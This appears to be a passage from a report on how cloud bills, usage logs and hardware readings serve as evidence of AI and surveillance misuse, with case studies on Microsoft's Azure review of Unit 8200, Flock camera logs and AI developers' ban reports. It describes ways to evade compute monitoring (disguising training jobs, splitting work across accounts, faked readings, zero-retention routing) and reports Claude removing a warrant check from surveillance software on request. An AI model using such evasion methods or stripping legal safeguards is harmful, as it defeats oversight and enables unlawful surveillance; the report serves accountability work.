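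A chip's built-in readings may be unreliable evidence when the suspect owns the data centre. Software under the operator's control collects them, so a dishonest operator could invent readings or replay ones from an innocent job. A defence ministry running its own servers has this control, whereas a customer who rents a machine normally can't control the provider's monitoring. An inspector's probe would avoid this problem, but only if somebody had installed it before the misuse.

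The distinction between training and use may become less helpful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers now make their systems more capable by using more computation when a model answers and by adapting finished models. If training and use start to look alike in hardware readings, classifiers will have more trouble separating them, and a rule that covers only training will miss more of what regulators care about.

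An investigator also can't tell from a label such as "running a finished model" whether the model was being used to hack into a bank. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether the data that providers collect could show that a job involved malicious hacking. The two classifiers from 2026 weren't designed to detect it.

### False alarms

Even a classifier that is 95% accurate can produce mostly false alarms if the offence is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are prohibited, and its classifier correctly identifies 95% of the prohibited jobs and 95% of the permitted ones. It will catch nine or ten of the prohibited jobs. It will also flag 5% of the 9,990 permitted jobs, or about 500, so fewer than one in 50 of the flagged jobs will be prohibited.

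Better classifiers reduce false alarms but don't eliminate them. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, a provider checking 10,000 jobs that included 10 training runs would get about 306 false alarms and 10 true ones. In their experiments 97% of the alarms were correct, but more than 60% of the jobs they tested were training runs. A provider can't expect such a high share of correct alarms when the jobs it is looking for are rare.

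The provider can reduce false alarms by checking the size of each job first. If only 50 of the 10,000 jobs are large enough to matter, and all 10 prohibited ones are among them, a classifier with 95% accuracy would raise about two false alarms and nine or ten true ones, few enough for someone to follow up each one. Heim and colleagues recommend filtering jobs by size, asking large customers to declare what they are doing, and looking more closely at doubtful cases. They think a 5% error rate may be too high for automatic reports to a regulator.

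Most AI training is legal, so an alarm from a training detector is not by itself evidence of an offence. If developers were required to report large training runs, investigators would have to compare the runs they had identified with the reports filed, and any unreported run would be suspicious.

A positive result is more conclusive when an inquiry begins with a suspect. If an employee's testimony has already put the probability that a certain job was a secret training run at 50%, a positive result at Rahman and Tajdari's error rates raises it to about 97%. If the earlier evidence put it at only 10%, the result raises it to about 78%. Provider records may therefore be more useful for testing an accusation than for searching through thousands of customers for a culprit. The 97% and 78% figures assume that the suspect's job resembles those in the experiments. Repeating the test on more data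 from the same job won't necessarily help, since the classifier may get an unusual program wrong every time.

### Identity and timing

Timing is relatively simple to check. An investigator can compare the times in the logs and bills with staff rosters, building passes or the date of an order. Timing may also determine whether there was an offence, since Biden's reporting requirement applied only from October 2023 to January 2025.

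Identity is harder to prove because the records lead to an account, which someone must then connect to a person. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), identity checks for rented hardware apply to the account as a whole, while those for a hosted model can apply to each request. A request log can therefore distinguish two employees on the same account if each has separate credentials, but a bill for a cluster of chips may show only which company rented it.

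People who want to avoid detection can split the work among several accounts or providers, buy through a reseller, or use someone else's credentials. All three methods obscure who did the work but still leave records of it.

Heim and colleagues think one provider could fairly easily spot a customer splitting a job across its data centres. Splitting the job among several companies is harder, although it is also more difficult to detect. If the legal threshold were somewhat above the size of existing models, a developer building the next generation might need more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few companies can supply computing on that scale.

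With the necessary legal orders, investigators working afterwards can collect every bill and add them up, so they don't depend on competitors sharing data with each other. Machines at different companies must also exchange data if they are training one model, and providers measure the traffic entering and leaving their networks. But it is hard to know which companies to ask for these records.

When a customer buys computing power through a reseller, the compute provider's bill names the reseller, and only the reseller may know who the customer is. The draft American rule of 2024 would have required foreign resellers of American computing power to identify their customers too. Without such a requirement, a careless reseller might have only a false name and a record of payment. The provider would still know how much computing power the reseller bought and when, but it might not know how much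 went to any one customer.

Stolen credentials are more dangerous for an inquiry because the bill and the log list the thief's use under the victim's name, even though the amounts and times are correct. An unfamiliar IP address or a sudden jump in the bill can reveal the theft. The three-person agency learned from such a jump that thieves had its keys. An investigator who starts with the account holder's name should look for both signs before accusing anybody.

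A customer can also try to disguise the job, and the most difficult disguises cut the accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to between 43% and 87%. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising the job slowed training by 28% to 69%. The same training would therefore take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, which increases the customer's bill.

### Purpose

When somebody misuses a finished model, the amount of computing may have nothing to do with the offence. Suppose a hospital and a police wiretapping unit each pay a cloud company to transcribe 5,000 hours of audio in the same month, using the same model in the same region. The hospital's recordings are doctors' dictated notes, while the police unit's are telephone calls, some of which it had no warrant to intercept.

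The two bills are identical apart from the customer's name. Hardware readings can't distinguish the jobs either, because the chips perform the same kind of calculation whether the speaker is describing a fracture or arranging to meet a lawyer. Even a perfect workload classifier would put both jobs in the same category. From the name on the account, the investigator can tell that the police unit is transcribing something, but the unit has many lawful reasons to do that.

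The quantity is more informative when there is a limit to compare it with. If the police unit had warrants for 20 telephone lines, and each line carried two hours of calls a day, it would have collected about 1,200 hours in the month. The bill for 5,000 hours might have an innocent explanation, such as a backlog of old recordings or a batch of witness interviews. But an official who had told a parliamentary committee that the unit transcribed only calls from those 20 lines would have to account for the difference. Storage figures played a similar part in Microsoft's review of the Israeli military's use of its Azure cloud.

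Invocation logs divide the monthly total into individual requests, which helps even when the logs contain no text. According to *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026), at least six of eleven gateways and cloud platforms can record the time and model for each request, linked to the caller, without keeping the content. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, can also return a label for the type of task if the caller asks for one. The label might show that a request was for translation rather than programming, but not whether the translation was lawful.

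For the wiretapping unit, a log without text could show that most of the requests were made with one officer's credentials, or that transcription began a week before a judge signed the first warrant. An investigator could then question that officer instead of the whole unit. The evidence would still be circumstantial, because the early requests might have involved recordings the police already held lawfully.

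A log that includes the submitted material and the results is much stronger evidence. The transcripts, or the names of the audio files, may identify the people on the line. Investigators can check those people against the warrants to find calls that no warrant covered. They don't need to know why the officer listened, because the offence is intercepting the call without authority.

Many rules on official surveillance prohibit searches that no case justifies, whatever the motive, so investigators often don't need to prove why someone ran a search. The detective who used an AI tool to find his former wife broke the rules if he had no case that justified the search. The log shows whom he searched for, and the case files show whether he had grounds. If he entered a made-up case number, the investigator can check whether the case exists. If he used the number of a real case, the investigator will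 have to ask someone who worked on it whether his former wife was connected to it.

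## Microsoft's review of Israeli military use of Azure

In 2025, journalists alleged that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, was storing millions of Palestinians' telephone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft refused to open its customer's files, so its lawyers reviewed the company's own business records. The records supported part of the allegation, and Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. However, the project had been running since 2022, and an earlier review had found nothing wrong.

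### The first review

By the spring of 2025, employees and journalists were asking whether the Israeli military was using Microsoft's products to harm civilians in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported finding no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people or that the Israel Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms of service. It described the ministry as an ordinary commercial customer that bought software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

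Microsoft admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or the ministry's work on a government cloud supplied by other companies. But neither limit explains why the review missed the telephone calls, which, according to the journalists, were stored on Azure in Microsoft's own data centres. Microsoft would have measured that storage to bill for it. It has not said publicly whether the first reviewers looked at the storage figures.

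One possible explanation is that the reviewers depended on what employees told them. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Some of the engineers in Israel who worked with Unit 8200 had served in it. The commentary relies on other people's reporting, and Microsoft has not publicly accused its staff of hiding anything.

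### The journalists' evidence

On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published a joint investigation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents the *Guardian* had obtained.

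According to this account, the head of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area of Azure. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit were soon in daily contact. The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but on Azure it began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

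Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Another said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank without a good enough reason, it looked for one in the recordings. Several insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft told the journalists that it had never known about the surveillance of civilians and that its work with Unit 8200 was about cybersecurity. In a statement after publication, the military denied that Microsoft was working or had ever worked with it "on the storage or processing of data".

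Unit 8200 went ahead with Azure even though some Israeli officials had seen a risk in relying on a foreign provider. +972 Magazine reports that the justice and finance ministries worried that lawsuits abroad might force a cloud company to hand over data suspected of being used to violate human rights. A 2022 Justice Ministry opinion mentioned French and German laws that require companies to check their supply chains for abuses.

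The journalists were already using provider records, because the leaked Microsoft documents included a figure for how much data the Israeli military was storing. No court had ordered the documents' release, and no privacy rule had prevented the journalists from combining them with intelligence officers' accounts of the stored files.

### How much audio the storage could hold

The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The *Guardian* equated the Dutch total with roughly 200 million hours of audio. The conversion depends on how much space each second of sound takes up:

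- A terabyte is a trillion bytes of eight bits each, so 11,500 terabytes is 9.2 × 10¹⁶ bits.
- 200 million hours is 7.2 × 10¹¹ seconds.
- Dividing the first number by the second gives about 128,000 bits, or 128 kilobits, for each second of audio.

That rate is plausible. Uncompressed telephone-quality sound, sampled 8,000 times a second at 16 bits per sample, takes up 128 kilobits a second, which is also a common setting for MP3 files. But mobile networks compress speech much more heavily, often to about 12 kilobits a second. If Unit 8200 kept the calls in that form, the same space would hold about 2.1 billion hours, more than ten times the *Guardian*'s figure.

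Either number would be hard to explain if the unit had recorded only suspects. If it had recorded 50,000 people since the start of 2022, the 200 million hours would average 4,000 hours per person, or more than three hours of calls a day for three and a half years. At the mobile rate, the average would be nearly 43,000 hours per person, more than the total hours in that period (fewer than 31,000).

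This reasoning works only if the data consisted of telephone calls, which can't be determined from the storage total. +972 Magazine says nobody could tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of Israeli army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft. Some of the data may have been video, which takes up far more space per hour than audio. At five megabits a second, a reasonable rate for high-definition footage, 11,500 terabytes would hold only about five million hours.

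### What the business records confirmed

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. It said the *Guardian* had raised "additional and precise allegations". The reviewers now knew which customer to examine, what kind of storage it was allegedly using and in which countries, so they could test a specific accusation instead of looking for problems in general.

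In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers instead used business records, including financial statements, internal documents, e-mails and messages. Smith said they had found evidence that supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including information about the Israeli defence ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

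Microsoft therefore disabled a set of one ministry unit's subscriptions, including those for cloud storage and AI services. Smith didn't name the unit, but the Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, citing the *Guardian*, identified it as Unit 8200. It also reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that the unit had violated the company's terms of service by storing the surveillance data.

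Smith's public finding was narrower than some of the news coverage. *Microsoft cuts Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), an Associated Press story in The Financial Express, reported that the review had found that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith said only that the evidence supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account. He gave two examples, buying storage and using AI services. Thousands of law-abiding customers do both, but the examples contradicted the military's statement that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

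Smith didn't explain which records supported which finding. Financial statements could show how much storage the ministry had bought and where. E-mails and messages might show what Microsoft's staff understood about the files. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. If an executive had written that in an e-mail, the e-mail would be much better evidence of misuse than any bill. Such e-mails may exist because engineers spent years building a custom system for the unit, whereas a customer who sets up storage through a website may never write to anyone at the provider.

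Microsoft later disclosed in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that it had also given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms of service. The company did not report how the ministry responded. The ministry was in the best position to answer the question the records raised, but Microsoft could act without a satisfactory answer because it was enforcing a contract. A prosecutor with the same evidence would still have had to prove what was in the files.

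Microsoft depended on journalists for information about what the files contained and how they were used. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that it had sources outside the company with "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those sources said that the files were intercepted calls and that the unit was recording a whole population, and they linked the recordings to air strikes and arrests. Microsoft has not published its own findings on any of these points.

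Nobody outside the inquiry can check how strong the internal evidence was, because Microsoft chose the law firm and released only a summary. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft estimated in 2023 that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. That expected revenue makes the September finding more credible than the one in May, since a company has little reason to invent evidence against a valuable customer. But by September Microsoft was under pressure to act, because employees had protested in public and 60 investors with $80 million in shares had asked it to review how it dealt with customers who misuse AI.

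### The data leaves Europe

The recordings may already have been gone by the time Microsoft cut off the unit. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which enforces European privacy law against Microsoft. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the ICCL alleges that the ministry began moving the data from European servers to Israel on 7 August, the day after the *Guardian*'s report.

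The ICCL says Microsoft made this possible by raising the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data can enter or leave an account at one time. Its evidence includes screenshots of an internal Microsoft system, which whistleblowers supplied. The group argues that by the time Microsoft opened its investigation on 15 August, the company had already weakened its ability to investigate and put the data beyond the reach of European authorities.

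Microsoft answered that customers own their data and that this customer chose to transfer it. It said the customer's actions "in no way impeded our investigation". That is believable for Microsoft's own review, because the company had already decided not to read the files. A European regulator with a legal order might have wanted to read them, and the transfer could have deprived it of the best evidence available in Europe.

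Moving so much data would leave traces in Microsoft's records. The ministry would have had to transfer an average of about 133 gigabits a second to take all 11,500 terabytes out of the Netherlands in the eight days before the review opened. Microsoft's network measurements should show a flow of that size, and its quota system should show who approved the increase. These records could help establish when the data left and whether Microsoft employees helped, even if nobody recovers the recordings. The Data Protection Commission said in December 2025 that it was assessing the complaint.

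Israeli officials' account fits an early transfer. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli news reports in which military officials said that Unit 8200 had expected the cut-off and backed up the data beforehand, and that the military had lost no operational capability. According to the *Guardian*'s sources, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft told *The Irish Times* that the customer had ended up storing it with another provider.

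### The final report and its new controls

Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026. Microsoft said that Covington had finished its work after the September announcement and that its factual findings "remain the same". Microsoft, Covington and the technical consultants never opened the ministry's content.

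The company promised changes in five areas:

- It will strengthen the checks it makes before signing national-security contracts.
- It will re-examine how it oversees employees who hold security clearances in certain foreign countries.
- It will periodically review its policies on acceptable use and national security, and how it applies them when a project grows or political conditions change.
- It will give employees clearer guidance on those policies and on when to refer a question upwards.
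- It has opened a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

The review of clearances addresses a problem that better record keeping wouldn't solve. An employee with an Israeli clearance might know what a military customer was storing but believe that the law forbade telling US headquarters. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that the investigators looked into whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties.

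The periodic reviews could catch a project that has grown far beyond its original purpose. Microsoft has not said how often it will hold them or whether a customer's access will lapse if nobody approves it again. None of the five commitments mentions checking storage or usage figures. A reviewer who compared a military customer's stated needs with its actual usage might have questioned the Dutch storage before a journalist did. Microsoft could make that comparison from its billing data without opening the customer's files.

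Microsoft's report also leaves out a change of management. In May 2026 the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after an investigation by the company's global leadership, and that several managers from the subsidiary's governance division had also left. According to The Decoder's account of the Globes report, Microsoft had examined whether its Israeli branch was open with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. Microsoft France temporarily took over management of the branch.

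### Criticism from both directions

Human rights groups thought Microsoft had done too little. On 26 September 2025, the day after the cut-off, Human Rights Watch and five other organisations wrote to the company. Human Rights Watch called the decision "an important first step" and urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributes to abuses (*Israel/Palestine*, 2025). It also said Microsoft had not disclosed whether it had carried out the more intensive checks that United Nations principles call for in conflict zones. Microsoft told the organisations it planned to reply at the end of October because it was still investigating.

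The final summary gave them only part of what they wanted. Microsoft said it carries out human rights checks continuously and had found ways to strengthen them in conflict areas. It did not announce a review of every Israeli contract, and it confirmed it still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI services, including translation. The ICCL's complaint also covers a second system, Al Minasseq. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*, the group alleges that Azure hosts critical parts of the system, which it describes as central to Israel's control of Palestinians' movement. Microsoft's published findings address the *Guardian*'s allegations and don't mention Al Minasseq.

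In Israel, critics objected that Microsoft had gone too far. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argues that losing the ability to store these calls could harm national security, because the military listens to them for signs of planned attacks. Berger welcomes technology companies as a check on surveillance, since courts and officials often defer to security agencies, but he doubts that the companies are well placed to judge which programs are justified. He also thinks governments may stop relying on private firms, especially foreign ones, if those firms can cut them off.

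Israel's defence ministry already seems to be moving in that direction. According to The Decoder, again citing Globes, its technology units have shifted much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, which promised to build data centres in Israel under a government contract called Nimbus. The contract was partly meant to keep government and security data out of foreign regulators' reach. A European regulator investigating a similar project hosted in Israel would have no servers in Europe to inspect, although the American parent companies might still hold billing records.

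### A dispute over recordings in an American court

The cut-off has also affected a criminal case in the United States. Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Palestinian from Gaza, is accused of taking part in the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The prosecution's evidence includes six recordings of phone calls from that day, which Israel's internal security service, the Shin Bet, gave to the FBI from a collection of 50. JNS's *US court records capture Gazan terrorist laughing during Oct. 7 massacre* (2026) describes transcripts, apparently from the same case, in which a man now living in Louisiana arranges for rifles and ammunition.

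A party that wants to use a recording in court normally has to show that it is authentic, for example by comparing a copy with the original. In October 2026, *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, an article on the American Orthodox Jewish news site The Yeshiva World, reported that the Shin Bet had told the FBI it could no longer open the originals. The originals were on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft had blocked access in September 2025. Al-Muhtadi asked the court to halt the authentication of the six recordings. The site had found no report of a ruling, and it noted that the copies may still be usable and that there is no evidence the originals were deleted.

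The Shin Bet's explanation is hard to reconcile with the officials' assurance that the military had backed everything up. The backup may have missed these files, or Israel may have copies that it can't present as originals. The Shin Bet is also separate from the military unit whose services Microsoft disabled, so the two may have shared the storage.

If The Yeshiva World describes the filing correctly, the Shin Bet has confirmed that an Israeli security agency kept intercepted telephone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's review could not establish this without opening the files. The filing concerns one man's calls on the day of an attack, so it doesn't show that Israel was recording a whole population. The public evidence for that claim still comes mainly from the intelligence officers who spoke to the journalists.

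## Other cases in which provider logs exposed misuse

In the Azure case, Microsoft's reviewers never read what their customer had stored. Investigators in other cases have had more evidence, including the reasons police officers typed into a search tool and the questions suspected spies asked a chatbot. These records were often better evidence of purpose than billing records, mainly because people had stated their purposes in them.

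### Police searches of licence plate cameras

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, sells police access to cameras that use AI to read the licence plates of passing cars. The cameras are in more than 5,000 American communities, according to *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, by the technology news site 404 Media. Officers can search for a car on their own department's cameras and on those that other agencies share with it. They have to enter a reason for each search, which is logged with the search. Each agency can run a "network audit", which lists the other agencies that have searched its cameras.

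A nationwide search therefore leaves an entry in the audit logs of thousands of agencies. Public-records laws let outsiders request those logs, so a journalist doesn't need the cooperation of the department that ran the search. A records request to the police in Danville, Illinois, produced a log of searches by departments across the country. 404 Media found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for the federal government, as an informal favour to it, or with a possible immigration purpose. The entries ran from 1 June 2024 to 5 May 2025, according to NextShark's *ICE gained backdoor access to nationwide license plate camera network*. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock Safety's license plate readers used for immigration enforcement* (2025) used the same log to identify five police agencies around Atlanta that had entered immigration-related reasons for their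 searches.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, had no contract with Flock, so Flock's customer list and invoices would not have revealed ICE's use of the cameras. That use came to light because local officers typed "ICE" or "immigration" as their reason for searching.

Flock said in its defence that local agencies control who can see their data, according to Security Systems News' *Flock Safety defends local control as ICE reportedly uses ALPR data*. However, data from three police departments showed that another federal agency, Customs and Border Protection, had regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One of the departments said it had not realised it was sharing data with the agency. Flock paused its federal pilot projects.

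Flock's chief executive then wrote in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that the company had reviewed the audit logs, that some of its public statements had been inaccurate, and that it had run limited pilots with two federal agencies. Flock could have checked those logs before making the statements.

The best-known search came from Johnson County, Texas, where an official searched license plate cameras for a woman and gave the reason "had an abortion, search for female". 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* reported that the search covered 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks and went back a month. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal. The search appeared in logs from two police departments in Washington state and one in Illinois. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later obtained logs showing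 an earlier search for the same woman. According to EFF, that search covered 17,684 cameras in 1,295 networks and went back a week.

The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her safety and that the search had nothing to do with a crime. Langley called the reporting misleading, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. 404 Media's *Police Said They Surveilled Woman Who Had an Abortion for Her 'Safety.'* cited court records contradicting the sheriff's account, which showed that his deputies were conducting a "death investigation" and had considered charging the woman. EFF found that her partner had reported her two weeks after the abortion and was later charged with domestic violence against her. The log entry was consistent with both explanations, since officers might search for a woman who has had an abortion to help her or to arrest her.

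If the official had typed "investigation", reporters reading the Washington logs would have had no reason to notice the entry. EFF notes that scores of entries give only that word. There are also too many entries for anyone to read them all. Briefly's *EFF's Investigations Expose Flock Safety's Surveillance Abuses*, a summary of the group's work, reports over 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies from December 2024 to October 2025, or about 36,000 a day.

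Analysts search the logs for particular words. According to Techdirt, EFF used this method to find searches connected with political demonstrations, and more than 80 agencies whose officers had used stereotypes of Romani people in their entries. The method works when officers are candid or careless, but an officer who knows that journalists read the logs can use less revealing words.

Agencies can also be slow to release the logs. Denver's police and Flock had both cited audit logs as a safeguard against misuse, yet the police and the mayor's office withheld the city's logs for more than three months, according to the ACLU of Colorado. When council members received a redacted copy in July 2025, the first search for ICE that it showed was more than a year old.

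### Flock's own audits

Until 2026, outsiders did most of the reading of these logs. In April of that year, according to Police Magazine (2026), Flock launched a tool that automatically checks for suspicious searches and alerts a department when someone's searches look unusual compared with the department's normal use.

In *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*, Croft (2026) describes dozens of cases in Georgia that led to arrests, resignations or suspensions. Savannah fired six police employees after the software flagged possible misuse. DeKalb County suspended eight after an audit. In Conyers, an audit found that a dispatch supervisor had allegedly used the system more than 30 times in about three months for purposes unrelated to police work. A former sheriff's employee in another county is accused of logging in more than 60 times in three weeks after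 he left the office, and faces charges including stalking.

One former officer was arrested in August 2026 over alleged searches in 2024 and 2025, so at least some of the log entries had been available for more than 18 months. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026), a catalogue from the libertarian law firm Institute for Justice, lists more than 100 incidents involving plate readers, including romantic stalking and wrongful stops.

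Langley presents the arrests as a success, telling a reporter that "Flock actually found cops that abused their power," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 13 August 2026 he announced that the audit tool would become compulsory. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) also promised required case codes, automatic lockouts and a default seven-day limit on keeping plate data. According to Fortune (2026), a user whose searches look abnormal will be locked out until the agency has reviewed those searches, and by 1 January customers must adopt the measures that used to be optional.

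A case code is better evidence than the word "investigation" because an auditor can look up the case, but someone has to do so. The ACLU (2026) doubts that the requirement will help, since officers have easily evaded earlier rules about giving reasons for searches. The Institute for Justice (2026) calls the changes "window dressing" and says that understaffed departments can't review their audit records effectively. In some towns the police chief administers the system, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that some chiefs have been fired or charged over misuse.

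Even with more staff, the tool would be better suited to catching a stalker than a department that routinely misuses the system, because it compares an officer's searches with the department's normal use. If half the officers in a department run searches for ICE every week, those searches are normal use. Outsiders still had to find the searches that Florida's wildlife police ran for ICE, which 404 Media discovered through public records. There were 38 in January 2026, according to *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* (2026), a summary by the campaign group Ban the Cams.

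Flock's cameras can also find vehicles without an officer running a search. They can compare every passing plate with lists of wanted vehicles, and one widely used list targets immigrants on ICE's behalf, according to EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026). Officers don't enter a reason when a camera finds a match, so this practice won't show up in a log of their searches.

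### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Unlike Flock's police customers, who had legitimate accounts, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used customers' stolen credentials to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft discovered the case in July 2024. According to its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group altered the service's capabilities and resold access, with instructions for making prohibited material such as sexual images of celebrities. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the users produced thousands of images that broke the companies' rules.

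Microsoft could examine how its service was used, but the account names belonged to the victims. When it sued ten unnamed people in Virginia in December 2024, it knew them only by the websites and tools they used. The court let Microsoft seize a website at the centre of the operation. After the court filings became public, members of the group blamed one another, and some e-mailed Microsoft to accuse their associates, The Record reported.

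Microsoft named four of the defendants in an amended complaint two months later. The complaint links one of them to code kept under his nickname on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. The service's records could show that someone was misusing customers' accounts, but Microsoft used evidence from outside the service to identify the people it accused.

### What model developers reconstruct

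OpenAI and Anthropic publish regular reports on people they have banned for misusing their models. These cases come closer to a full reconstruction than the others, because the companies' investigators can often read the conversations. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking and related activity. Its investigators start from automated detection, staff reports, tips from partners and public information, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*.

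The most relevant case for government misuse comes from Mali. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's state intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the software that writes a dossier on any telephone number.

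Anthropic could use the conversations to identify the agency, the purpose and the legal safeguard that the consultant wanted to avoid. A bill would have shown only that one subscriber was writing a lot of software. The finished platform runs on local machines with a different AI model, so Anthropic couldn't see whom the agency went on to watch, and banning the consultant stopped his work with Claude but didn't shut down the platform.

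Conversations can also identify people who have falsified their account details. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Iran, so three propagandists there registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location. But they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Anthropic checked these statements against official branding on their documents and public information about them.

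Another set of records came from customers who didn't know they were using Claude. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One user, probably affiliated with China's military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The user believed Moonshot's model was doing the analysis. An investigator who traced the user's account would have gone to Moonshot, although Anthropic had also received the request.

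The timing of requests can also be revealing. A weapons group in Yemen used Claude to work on guidance software, test-fired a rocket, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic points out that governments and United Nations panels have traditionally pieced together what they know about such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources.

OpenAI has found that people running deceptive operations also use ChatGPT for office work. Users in a Chinese-linked operation had it polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Russians who ran a fake research centre in Latin America used it mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that in most cases OpenAI did not see them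 create campaign material with its models. Much of what the centre published was apparently original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

Such reports are valuable evidence of what the operators planned but weaker evidence of what the operators achieved, since people who write to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic likewise couldn't verify the millions of views that an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia counted with its own software. It also linked an influence operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, but it couldn't confirm whether testimony ghost-written for a United Nations meeting had reached its audience.

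Sometimes the AI developer can't read the conversations. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform sent traffic through a service with zero data retention to hide the content. Its developers were less careful with the other accounts they used for their own programming work, and discussed their customers there. Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days and the virologists continued to reach Claude through zero-retention services.

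### When the bill is the first sign

When someone uses a stolen key to a model, the key's owner is billed and may therefore notice the misuse before the provider does. The three-person agency did so when one day's charges came to roughly a thousand times its usual monthly bill.

The agency could tell from the bill that something was wrong, how much it had cost and which company's models the thieves had used, but not who the thieves were or what they had asked Claude to do. To find that out, an investigator would need the IP addresses in the management log and the prompts, if anyone had kept them.

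A jump in the bill is a less reliable sign of theft for large customers. If a company spends $2 million a month on AI and a thief adds $500 a day, the bill rises by less than 1%, which nobody would notice unless the company broke its spending down by user or key. Anthropic described criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A surprising bill is also of little help against an official who misuses a tool the agency pays for. Bills expose theft because the victim pays them, but here the agency expects the charge, and the official's searches may cost a few cents. If the whole agency is involved, the people who receive the bill already know what it is for.

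### Who had a reason to look

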